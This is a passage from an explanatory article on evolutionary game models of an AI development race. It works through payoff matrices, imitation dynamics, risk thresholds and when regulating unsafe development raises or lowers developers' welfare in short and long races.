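# Evolutionary game models of an AI development race: when regulation helps and when it harms

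## What do these models ask, and how do they work?

Evolutionary game models of an AI development race are mathematical models of companies or countries competing to be first with a powerful AI system. Each developer repeatedly chooses between two actions. Safe play follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow the work. Unsafe play skips them and moves faster, but risks a setback. From time to time, developers look at how others are faring and copy those who do better. Researchers use the models to work out which behaviour spreads, whether it is also best for the developers as a group, and what happens when a regulator steps in. Depending on speed and risk, Safe play may spread without regulation, or it may fail to spread even though all developers would be better off if it did. In other cases, Safe play would leave the group worse off than Unsafe play, so a rule against Unsafe play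 does harm.

The Anh Han, a researcher at Teesside University in England, built the baseline model with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts, and they and their collaborators did much of the later work.

### Origins

The research programme grew out of a worry about the language of racing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a related argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competitive pressure could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and that the remedy may require solving a collective action problem, in which parties who each pursue their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

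There was little formal work on the subject. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published a model in 2016, but *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) objected that it left out how teams adapt their strategies over time and how rewards or penalties could change this. The 2019 paper was a research agenda funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The plan was to start with baseline models, then study incentives that competitors apply to one another, such as refusing to share knowledge with a careless team, and then incentives from institutions with a budget and some authority. Han and colleagues could borrow from existing models of climate negotiations, but a missed climate target hurts everyone, whereas they assumed that the risk in an AI race falls more on the team that ignores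 safety. The baseline model starts from this assumption, which is contestable.

Han, Pereira and colleagues then set out the full model in *To Regulate or Not* (2019), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2020. The abstract of the journal version cites the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences. Companies that wrongly believe they are in a race may start one.

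### Two small games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table of what a player gets for each combination of choices. The next table uses illustrative numbers, not those of the race model. Each number is the payoff to the developer in the row, and the rival faces the same table.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
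|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 3 | 0 |
| Play Unsafe | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer gets one unit more by playing Unsafe than by playing Safe (4 instead of 3 if the rival plays Safe, 1 instead of 0 if the rival plays Unsafe). Two developers who reason this way both play Unsafe and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both played Safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, is for both to play Unsafe.

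Change the numbers a little and the problem is different.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 4 | 0 |
| Play Unsafe | 3 | 2 |

Now the best reply to Safe is Safe, and the best reply to Unsafe is Unsafe. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. It has two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which both are Safe. The obstacle to reaching it is each player's doubt that the other will choose Safe.

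People disagree about which of these games an AI race resembles. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models a one-off race to superintelligence between two sides. The winner gains at the loser's expense, unless it loses control of its own system, which is a disaster for both. If loss of control is unlikely, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a certain probability, the game becomes a stag hunt, and this threshold is lower when the disaster is worse relative to the gains from winning. The post concludes that an agreement to hold back could sustain itself, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

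Developers may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists. If most of them are already playing Unsafe in the second table, the first to switch gets almost nothing. The evolutionary models address this problem by tracking how the population moves from one state to another.

### Copying what works

John Maynard Smith and George R. Price founded evolutionary game theory in 1973 with a study of contests between animals. They asked which strategies multiply, rather than what a rational player should choose. A high payoff means more offspring in biology, and success that others imitate in a model of companies. Han (2022) stresses in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that a strategy's success depends on how common the other strategies are, so the conditions for success change as behaviour spreads.

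The older mathematics assumes an infinitely large population, in which shares rise and fall without any element of chance. The race models assume a finite one, with 100 developers in the baseline examples, and there luck matters. Each developer's payoff is its average over encounters with all the others. One developer, A, then compares its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another developer, B, picked at random, and adopts B's strategy with probability

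1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))).

Physicists call this expression the Fermi function, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) introduced it to the study of finite populations. β is the selection strength. When β is zero, the probability of copying is one half whatever the payoffs. As β grows, developers come closer to always copying the better performer and never the worse.

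Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table and half of a population of 100 is Safe. A Safe developer meets 49 other Safe developers and 50 Unsafe ones, for an average payoff of (49 × 3 + 50 × 0)/99, or about 1.48. An Unsafe developer averages (50 × 4 + 49 × 1)/99, or about 2.52. With β at 0.1, the value in many of the baseline examples, a Safe developer that compares itself with an Unsafe one switches with probability 0.526, and an Unsafe developer that compares itself with a Safe one switches with probability 0.474. The bias toward Unsafe is therefore slight, and many developers switch to the strategy with the lower payoff. With β at 1, the first probability would be 0.737. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Even at β = 0.1, a payoff gap of 50 units gives a probability above 0.99, and gaps of about that size occur when the prize for winning is large.

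### Takeover and the long run

Imitation can't change the population once every developer uses the same strategy, so the models also have developers occasionally try another strategy at random, which biologists call mutation. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next mutation. The population therefore holds at most two strategies at a time, and nearly always just one. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) credits Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof with proving that the whole process then reduces to jumps between uniform populations.

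The size of each jump's chance is the fixation probability, the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over. Write Z for the population size and D(j) for the payoff lead of the newcomer's strategy over the resident one when j developers use it. Under the Fermi rule the formula in *To regulate or not* simplifies to

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD(1)) + e^(−β[D(1) + D(2)]) + … + e^(−β[D(1) + … + D(Z−1)])).

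If payoffs make no difference, every term equals 1 and ρ is 1/Z, so the probability of taking over by pure luck is 1 per cent in a population of 100. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Unsafe's payoff lead happens to be about 1.03 at every stage. A lone Unsafe developer among 99 Safe ones then takes over with probability 0.098, almost ten times the chance level, while a lone Safe developer among 99 Unsafe ones takes over with a probability of about 1 in 275,000. The gap is so large because the small bias in each act of copying compounds.

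The modeller uses these probabilities to build a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In each state, the whole population plays the same strategy. With three strategies there are three states, and from each the experimenter is equally likely to try either of the other two strategies. The stationary distribution gives the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run. With the two strategies of the prisoner's dilemma, the population spends about 99.996 per cent of the time in the all-Unsafe state. The charts in these papers call this share the "frequency" of a strategy. A frequency of 80 per cent means that the whole population plays the strategy 80 per cent of the time, not that it settles into a mixture in which four companies out of five play it.

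Often the direction of the stronger flow is all one needs to know. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if a lone A is more likely to take over a population of B than the reverse. ("Risk" here has nothing to do with AI accidents.) Dividing one fixation probability by the other cancels most of the formula and leaves e^(β[D(1) + … + D(Z−1)]). If π_AB stands for the payoff of A against B, and so on, the sum in the exponent comes to

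½[(Z − 2)π_AA + Zπ_AB − Zπ_BA − (Z − 2)π_BB].

In a large population the difference between Z and Z − 2 hardly matters, and A risk-dominates B when

π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB.

Each side is the total a strategy earns against one opponent of each kind. Since β only multiplies the exponent, it changes how lopsided the flow is but not its direction. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of the field, notes that this link holds at any strength of selection under the Fermi rule, but only when selection is weak under the older Moran process, a birth-and-death model from genetics.

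In the stag hunt, Safe scores 4 + 0 = 4 and Unsafe scores 3 + 2 = 5, so Unsafe is risk-dominant even though everyone prefers the Safe equilibrium. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, the population is Safe about 0.5% of the time. Raising the payoff for mutual safety from 4 to 6 makes Safe risk-dominant, by 6 to 5, and the population is then Safe 99% of the time. Both versions have the same equilibria, so you can't tell them apart by listing their equilibria.

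The shortcut can fail in games that favour whichever strategy is rarer, because two strategies then persist side by side. The same review points out that the time to takeover in such games grows exponentially with population size, and in practice takeover never happens. The two games above are not of that type. More generally, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), which uses the same method, cites several studies for the view that the shortcut holds well beyond the limit of vanishingly rare experiments.

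### Why the authors did not look for one equilibrium

Han and his co-authors had little data to calibrate a more detailed model. The journal abstract cites the lack of accessible data on the alleged race as the reason for building theoretical models, and Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, adds that data on a technology's risk are usually missing early in its development, when regulators would most need them. The models therefore vary speed and risk over wide ranges to find where the outcome changes. The results are conditional statements (if the risk exceeds a certain level, safety prevails) rather than forecasts, so a policymaker who does not know the risk cannot tell which condition applies.

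The method also assumes less about the players. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a later paper whose model includes users and regulators, argues that agents who copy whoever is doing better need neither full rationality nor complete information. That seems to fit managers who see a rival ship early and prosper, but it fits less well with a laboratory that slows down because it foresees an accident that has not yet happened to anyone. Agents copy strategies that have produced better results, so foresight enters these models only to the extent that the modeller has included the expected loss in the payoffs.

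These models can have several equilibria. The 2019 agenda predicted that there would be more of them when more than two teams race, and it proposed studying how likely a population is to reach the desirable ones. Fixation probabilities and the stationary distribution measure this likelihood.

### What a population of developers can be

A population of one hundred interchangeable developers fits frontier AI poorly, since a handful of companies lead the field. Han describes the population as development teams and gives companies and nations as examples. The race is for supremacy in some domain, which could be as narrow as self-driving cars, where a hundred competing teams is not absurd. In the baseline model, only two developers meet in any one race; they are drawn from the population and learn from its results. According to the agenda, a race might narrow to "only a few or even two" teams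 by its later stages. On a looser reading, the population could include past projects, smaller firms, teams within a company, and anything else whose results a leading laboratory might study before settling its own policy.

The same formulas apply if the population is only the five or so companies at the frontier, but the results are less extreme. With Z = 5 and β = 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, the population is all-Unsafe about 67 per cent of the time, down from 99.996 per cent, because chance has a larger effect among five players. Stronger selection reduces that effect, and at β = 1 the figure is back to 99.9 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on β, which represents how closely companies follow one another's results. Its value in the baseline model was chosen rather than measured.

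A small population can reverse the result. In the improved stag hunt, where mutual safety has a payoff of 6, the large-population test favours Safe. With five developers, the exact expression favours Unsafe, and the population is Safe only 46 per cent of the time. This happens because no developer races against itself, so each has only four rivals. Safe, which does well mainly when rivals are also Safe, therefore loses much of its advantage. With a hundred developers, the effect is not visible.

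## Why does ignoring safety win a short race, and when does everyone lose by it?

In Han and colleagues' baseline race model, two developers drawn from the population compete to finish a project of W steps. A developer that plays Safe completes one step per round, while one that plays Unsafe completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, Always Safe needs 100 rounds to finish and Always Unsafe needs about 67. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which represents supremacy in some domain of AI. If both finish together, they split the prize.

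In each round, the two developers also share a fixed market benefit, b, for intermediate products, in proportion to their speed. Playing Safe costs c per round, while playing Unsafe costs nothing. A race is short if the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than b, so that finishing first matters most.

A developer that plays Unsafe in every round has a probability p_r of suffering a setback, in which it loses everything it has gained, including the prize. This risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer plays Unsafe, so playing Safe in half the rounds halves it. The full model also has a detection probability, the chance in each round that Unsafe play is detected and earns nothing in that round, but this matters mainly in long races.

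### A single round

Without detection, the payoffs in one round are as follows. Each entry is the payoff to the developer in the row.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Play Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

In their main examples, Han and colleagues set the benefit b = 4, the cost of safety c = 1 and the speed of an Unsafe developer s = 1.5. Two Safe developers each get half the benefit minus the cost of safety, which leaves them 1 each. If one plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe developer gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after the cost of safety, while its faster rival gets 2.4 and has no safety cost.

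| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing Unsafe gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Two Unsafe developers also do better than two Safe ones, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) makes this point about an experiment that gave people the same four payoffs. Within a single round, private and common interest don't conflict, and there is no reason to play Safe. The conflict appears only with the setback, which applies to the whole race.

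### A whole race

We can now work out what each of the model's three strategies earns over an entire race. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their action. Conditionally Safe plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous action. Han and colleagues included it because similar strategies are known to support cooperation in other repeated games.

Write π_SU for the round payoff of a Safe developer against an Unsafe one, and likewise for the other three combinations. Write R for W/s, the number of rounds an Unsafe developer needs. The average payoffs per round, again without detection, are:

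| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/2W + π_SS | π_SU | B/2W + π_SS |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + π_UU) | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + [π_US + (R − 1)π_UU]/R) |
| Conditionally Safe | B/2W + π_SS | [π_SU + (R − 1)π_UU]/R | B/2W + π_SS |

Two Safe developers finish together after W rounds and get half the prize each, or B/2W per round. An Unsafe developer that faces a Safe one wins the whole prize in only W/s rounds, or sB/W per round. The factor 1 − p_r is its chance of avoiding the setback. The Safe developer in the same race gets none of the prize, so its entry doesn't include B.

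The published examples use a prize of 10,000. With W = 100, a Safe developer's prize averages 100 per round, which is 25 times the round benefit, so this is a short race. The payoffs below assume a setback probability of 0.6.

| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Always Unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| Conditionally Safe | 51 | 2.0 | 51 |

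For example, Always Unsafe against Always Safe earns 0.4 × (150 + 2.4), or about 61. Against another Always Unsafe developer it earns 0.4 × (75 + 2), or 30.8. Han and colleagues' published charts for this case use a detection probability of 0.5 rather than zero, but this changes none of the four payoffs between Always Safe and Always Unsafe by much more than one unit. An Unsafe developer that is detected loses the income of a round, which is a small part of its payoff in a short race.

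### Why Unsafe wins

Against a Safe rival, a developer earns 51 by playing Safe throughout and 61 by playing Unsafe throughout. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 by playing Safe and 30.8 by playing Unsafe. Unsafe is therefore the better reply to both. But when every developer chooses Unsafe, through reasoning or imitation, each earns 30.8 instead of the 51 it would earn if all played Safe, so the race as a whole is a prisoner's dilemma.

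According to the journal abstract, developers who ignore safety are ["bound to win the race but at a cost to society"]. An Always Unsafe developer always finishes ahead of a Safe rival, but in six races out of ten it suffers a setback and gets nothing. Its average payoff is still higher because in the other four it gets the whole prize instead of half, and takes two thirds as long to get it. A cautious company would find half the prize for certain attractive, but developers in the model copy whoever has the higher average payoff, regardless of risk.

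Because developers imitate more successful ones, this advantage can spread Always Unsafe through the whole population. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, a single Always Unsafe developer in an Always Safe population has a probability of about 0.65 of eventually being copied by everyone, compared with 0.01 if payoffs had no effect on imitation. Always Safe almost never spreads through an Always Unsafe population in the same way.

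Safe developers lose a short race because safety work takes time, and the money it costs barely matters. If a government paid the entire bill, so that c fell from 1 to 0, two Safe developers would each earn 52 instead of 51, but a developer that switched to Unsafe against a Safe rival would still earn 61. In a short race, a subsidy for safety work would therefore have to be large compared with the prize, not just the cost of the work, unless it also made Safe development faster.

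Unsafe play also benefits from the assumption that nobody gets the prize when a setback wipes out an Unsafe developer, even if its rival is Safe. By contrast, a developer whose Unsafe rival is caught takes the whole market for that round. Suppose that the survivor of a setback also took the prize, and that setbacks struck two Unsafe developers independently. A calculation with the numbers above then gives a Safe developer 60.6 against an Unsafe rival instead of 0.6, because it collects the prize in six races out of ten. Two Unsafe developers would earn 48.8 each. Each strategy would be the better reply to the other, so the population would tend towards a roughly even mixture of the two.

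Which assumption is better depends on the kind of setback. If one company's accident leads governments to close the market, or destroys public trust in the technology, there may be no prize left for a careful rival. If the careless company only goes bankrupt or has to withdraw its product, a careful rival could well take the market. The published model fits the first kind of accident.

### Why reciprocity does not help

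In many repeated games, copying the rival's last move protects a cooperative player. The best-known example is tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who uses it may lose the first round to a defector, but then defects too and loses nothing more. The loss is small because the first round is only one of many. Two players who both use the strategy cooperate in every round.

Conditionally Safe does the same thing here but earns almost nothing. Against Always Unsafe, it completes one step in the first round while its rival completes one and a half. From the second round on, it also plays Unsafe and moves just as fast, so it stays half a step behind until the finish, and the rival takes the whole prize of 10,000. Conditionally Safe earns about 2 per round, compared with 0.6 for Always Safe.

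Retaliation also barely hurts the developer it is aimed at. Always Unsafe earns 61.0 per round against a rival that never retaliates and 60.8 against one that retaliates from the second round, because retaliation reduces its round income but does not affect the prize. In the usual repeated game, the threat of retaliation works because the remaining rounds are worth more than the gain from cheating once. In a short race, nearly all the value is in the prize at the end, and the first round has already decided who gets it.

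Han and colleagues therefore find that adding Conditionally Safe to a population of the two simpler strategies does not change the outcome of a short race. Always Safe and Conditionally Safe behave identically against each other, since neither does anything that would make the other stop being Safe. A population can therefore drift from one to the other by chance without changing what developers do.

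The result depends on both developers having the same top speed, so that neither can make up lost ground, and on any lead, however small, being enough to win. The threat would regain some force if the developer who was behind could speed up for a while, or if the leader sometimes had a setback. The model also requires a conditional developer to begin with Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a strategy that begins with Unsafe and then copies its rival. This strategy avoids losing the first round, but only by giving up on safety before the rival has done anything, and two developers who both use it play Unsafe throughout.

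The published payoff for Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe leaves out the setback risk. Conditionally Safe plays Unsafe in all but one of about 67 rounds against this opponent, so by the model's general rule it should face nearly the full risk. One could justify the omission with a rule that Fernández Domingos and Han use in their experiment, where a setback can strike only a developer that wins or ties. Applying the general rule would cut the payoff from about 2.0 to 0.8. The difference is unimportant in a short race, where the prize is far larger than either figure, but it matters more in a long race, which has no large prize.

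### The two thresholds

Whether Unsafe play prevails, and whether that is bad for the group, depends on the setback probability and the speed advantage. In a short race it is possible to leave out the round payoffs, which are small, and count only the prize. Measured in units of B/W, the payoffs are then:

| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

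To find out which uniform population is better off, compare the two entries on the diagonal. All-Safe gives the higher payoff when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)s/2, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The condition compares the chance of losing everything with the benefit of finishing sooner. With s = 1.5, developers who ignore safety take two thirds as long to finish, so the extra speed is worth the risk as long as they lose everything in fewer than one race in three.

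Risk dominance shows which behaviour prevails. Against one opponent of each kind, Safe gets 1/2 + 0 in total. Unsafe gets (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, or three halves of (1 − p_r)s. Safe comes out ahead when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 is the ratio of an Unsafe developer's share of the prize to a Safe developer's, with each share added up over both kinds of rival. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, for a total of three halves. A Safe developer gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one, for a total of one half. The same condition holds for Conditionally Safe, which also gets none of the prize against Always Unsafe.

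For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. These approximations are close to the exact values. With the round payoffs included and W = 100, the exact matrix gives 0.34 for the welfare threshold and 0.775 for the point at which Always Safe risk-dominates Always Unsafe. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a later paper from the same group, also starts from these two thresholds.

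| Speed advantage s | All-Safe is better for the group above p_r = | Safe play prevails above p_r = |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

These probabilities are high. At a speed advantage of 1.5, safety prevails without help only if a developer that never takes precautions can expect to lose everything more than three times out of four.

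The gap between the thresholds is 2/(3s), so it is widest when the speed advantage is small. The developer in front takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead, so a developer that switches to Unsafe against a Safe rival doubles its share. If Unsafe play is only 10 per cent faster, though, the group gains so little that a 9 per cent chance of losing everything cancels the gain. A bigger speed advantage raises the private reward, but it also gives the group more reason to accept the risk.

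This result comes from the winner-takes-all rule and holds even at a speed advantage barely above 1. At exactly 1, both developers finish together and split the prize, and the temptation to ignore safety nearly disappears. In real markets, a company that launches a week before its competitor may gain customers, but it seldom gains all of them. If the market divides more evenly, the gap at small speed advantages should be narrower than in the model.

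### Three zones

The thresholds divide combinations of speed and risk into three zones, which the table lists for s = 1.5. "Best for the group" means the highest average payoff for the developers.

| Zone | Setback probability | Best for the group | What prevails | Effect of suppressing Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | below 0.33 | all Unsafe | Unsafe | lowers welfare |
| Dilemma zone | 0.33 to 0.78 | all Safe | Unsafe | raises welfare |
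| Compliance zone | above 0.78 | all Safe | Safe | none in the long run |

The worked example, with its setback probability of 0.6, lies in the dilemma zone. A rule that made every developer Safe would raise the average payoff by about two thirds, from 30.8 to 51. No developer would switch to Safe on its own, because the first to switch would drop to a payoff of 0.6. This is the familiar argument for regulation, and the model supports it throughout the dilemma zone in a short race between two developers. The zone is larger when there are more than two competitors.

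If the setback probability is 0.2 instead, the same rule makes developers worse off. When all of them play Unsafe, they now earn 61.6 on average, so forcing them to play Safe lowers their average payoff by 10.6, or about 17 per cent. The loss would be greater with a lower risk or a higher speed advantage. Han and colleagues find that social welfare in the short race is highest at low risk and high speed, where Unsafe play prevails. They warn that a misplaced rule, which Han calls over-regulation, would destroy that welfare. The conclusion depends on counting only what developers earn per round, which treats an early finish as a benefit and leaves out harm to users.

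In the compliance zone, at a setback probability of 0.9, for example, developers earn 7.7 if all are Unsafe and 51 if all are Safe. Safe play prevails in the long run, so developers would eventually adopt it without a rule, but this may take a while. A lone Safe developer among Unsafe ones earns only 0.6, compared with 7.7 for staying Unsafe, so the first to switch loses even in this zone. Calculated from the published payoffs with 100 developers and β = 0.1, the probability that Safe play spreads from one developer to all the others is about 1 in 6,600, far below the 1 in 100 expected from chance alone. Safe play still prevails in the model because Unsafe play is far less likely to spread through a Safe population. The model's long-run frequencies don't reflect how many failed attempts come first.

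So if an industry has already settled into Unsafe play, regulation could still be useful in the compliance zone by helping the industry leave it sooner. Han and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that incentives could speed up the right behaviour in both the compliance and innovation zones. Their reason is that developers may still be experimenting too much and imitating success too little.

A regulator needs to respond differently in each of the three zones, but they look much alike from outside. Developers play Unsafe in both the innovation zone and the dilemma zone, so seeing companies cut corners doesn't tell a regulator whether to stop them. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments are much harder to get right here than in the prisoner's dilemma or in public goods games, where people decide how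 much to contribute to a common fund. In those games more cooperation is always better for the group, so a regulator may push too weakly but can't push in the wrong direction, whereas in the race it can do either.

The zone boundaries do not move if a setback also hurts the rival. Han and colleagues tested this by letting an Unsafe developer's disaster destroy some or all of what the other developer had earned, and in the short race they found the same two thresholds. The payoff matrix makes this result almost inevitable. A Safe developer that faces an Unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has only its round income left to lose. At a setback probability of 0.6, a disaster that wiped out both sides would reduce its average payoff from 0.6 to 0.24. When both developers are Unsafe, the extension adds no extra loss, so their setback factor is unchanged. The test is therefore weak evidence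 about disasters whose victims have more at stake, such as the public.

The journal article and the preprint contain the same matrices, thresholds and zones, but "the race for AI supremacy" in the preprint's title became "an idealised AI race" in the journal's. Han and colleagues warned against "blindly imposing regulations" in the preprint and changed this to "imposing regulations for all risk and timing conditions" in the journal. The later phrasing fits the mathematics better, because the model gives a reason to oppose the same rule for every technology, not regulation in general.

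### Two different games in the dilemma zone

The published matrix implies that the dilemma zone, which the papers treat as one region, contains two different games. Against a Safe rival, the payoff is (1 − p_r)s for Unsafe and 1/2 for Safe, in units of the prize per round. Unsafe is therefore the better reply to Safe only when p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is about 0.67 for s = 1.5. Below that point the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the worked example, and above it the best reply to a Safe rival is also Safe.

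At a setback probability of 0.7, for instance, the payoffs are:

| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 45.7 | 23.1 |

This is a stag hunt. No developer gains by leaving an all-Safe population, because switching to Unsafe brings 45.7 instead of 51. Yet Unsafe prevails in the long run because it is risk-dominant, meaning that its payoffs against the two strategies add up to more than Safe's (68.8 against 51.6). A Safe developer does very badly against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one earns only a little less than it would if both were Safe. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation between learning agents, attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear that the partner will not cooperate, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed.

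In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to be Safe doesn't hold by itself, so policy has to change the payoffs and keep them changed. In the worked example, playing Unsafe against a Safe rival gains 10 units per round, so a reliable penalty would have to exceed 10 to make that unprofitable. It would have to exceed about 20 to make Safe play risk-dominant. If the penalty lapsed, Unsafe play would return.

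In the stag hunt, it may be enough to get developers to play Safe once and assure each of them that the others will comply, for example through inspections or a joint public commitment. Like the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between states to build artificial superintelligence as a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". It also argues that states are unlikely to escape a true prisoner's dilemma by promising each other rewards or penalties, since no realistic commitment could match the stakes if survival is in question.

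However, coordination has to reach most developers at once. At a setback probability of 0.7, Safe developers do better than Unsafe ones only when more than about 81 per cent of developers are already Safe. This threshold falls to 59 per cent at a probability of 0.75, and approaches 100 per cent near the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma. A few careful companies that agreed to play Safe would therefore be worse off than before if the rest did not change.

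An all-Safe population is not permanently secure either. With 100 developers, β = 0.1 and a setback probability of 0.7, a single developer that tries Unsafe play has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of starting a takeover. This is far below the chance level, but with enough such attempts a takeover eventually happens, and a return to Safe play is then almost impossible. At β = 1 the chance of a collapse is too small to matter. Depending on β, "coordination alone" may therefore be sufficient for any period of practical interest, or it may need renewing from time to time.

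In the short-race approximation, the prisoner's dilemma also always covers three quarters of the range between the two thresholds, and the stag hunt covers the rest. For s = 1.5 the stag hunt runs only from 0.67 to 0.78, so a regulator would need an unusually good estimate of the risk to be confident that the race falls inside it. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt does more harm than the reverse. If a regulator relies on a one-off agreement when the true setback probability is 0.6, the agreement will probably collapse, since a lone defector then has a 65 per cent chance of taking over. If it keeps a penalty in place when the probability is 0.7, it loses nothing in the model, where enforcement is free and all-Safe is the best outcome. The penalty is a risk only if the setback probability might be as low as a third.

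## Why can a long race call for the opposite policy?

Han and colleagues model a long race by keeping the prize at 10,000 and raising the number of steps to a million. The prize per round, B/W, falls from 100 to 0.01, while the round benefit b stays at 4. An Always Unsafe developer still finishes ahead of a Safe rival, but finishing first adds almost nothing to its average payoff, nearly all of which comes from intermediate products.

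*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the baseline paper, found that developers who respond to Unsafe play by playing Unsafe themselves would keep a long race largely safe, even under weak monitoring. The revised version of January 2020 also concluded that developers in some long races are too careful, and that policy should encourage them to take risks.

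### Retaliation works when the prize is remote

The next table shows the payoffs per round in a long race with no detection and a setback probability of 0.3. The other values are the same as in the short race (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5), and the table leaves out the prize because it is so small.

| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
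| Always Unsafe | 1.68 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Conditionally Safe | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a short race, Conditionally Safe loses the prize in the first round and never recovers. In this long race, its Unsafe rival can exploit it only in the first of about 667,000 rounds. From the second round on, the two get equal shares of the market.

Against one opponent of each kind, Conditionally Safe earns 1 + 2 = 3 and Always Unsafe earns 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8, so Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant and safe play tends to prevail. But a population of Conditionally Safe developers plays Safe throughout and earns 1 per round, while an all-Unsafe population would earn 1.4. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator should promote risk-taking in this part of the long race. This is also a dilemma zone, but the remedy is the opposite of the one for a short race.

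### The conditions

Write p_fo for the detection probability. All-Safe gives the group a higher payoff than all-Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)),

and Conditionally Safe risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c) / (2b(1 − p_fo²)).

The second threshold is always half the first. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.25. Below 0.25, Unsafe play is best for the developers and prevails. Above 0.5, Safe play is best for them and prevails. The reversed dilemma lies between the two thresholds.

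With no detection, the first condition simplifies to p_r > 2c/b. Since b/2 is one developer's share of the market, 2c/b is the fraction of its income spent on safety. For the group, safety is worth its cost when the chance of losing everything exceeds that fraction. In the worked example, safety takes half of a developer's income, so the threshold is high. If it took a tenth, the two thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.05, and the reversed dilemma would nearly vanish.

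The speed advantage s appears in neither condition. Two Unsafe developers are equally fast, so they split the market as two Safe ones do, and reaching a remote prize sooner is worth very little. Han and colleagues describe the behaviour to be promoted as "speedy innovation", but in the long race the developers gain by not paying for safety. Speed still affects how well Always Safe does, because that strategy never retaliates. With no detection, Always Safe risk-dominates Always Unsafe only above a setback probability of 0.64 when s is 1.5, and above 0.8 when s is 3. Without Conditionally Safe developers, this long race with s at 1.5 would therefore have an ordinary dilemma, with too little safety, at setback probabilities between 0.5 and 0.64.

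### What detection does

Detection matters little in a short race, but in a long one it reduces nearly everything an Unsafe developer earns. A developer caught playing Unsafe gets no benefit that round, and its rival takes the whole market unless the rival is caught too. Two Unsafe developers lose the whole benefit only when both are caught, which happens with probability p_fo², hence the factor 1 − p_fo². At a detection probability of 0.3, they lose only 9 per cent of the market between them on average.

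The following thresholds are calculations from the published payoffs, with s = 1.5 and the prize left out.

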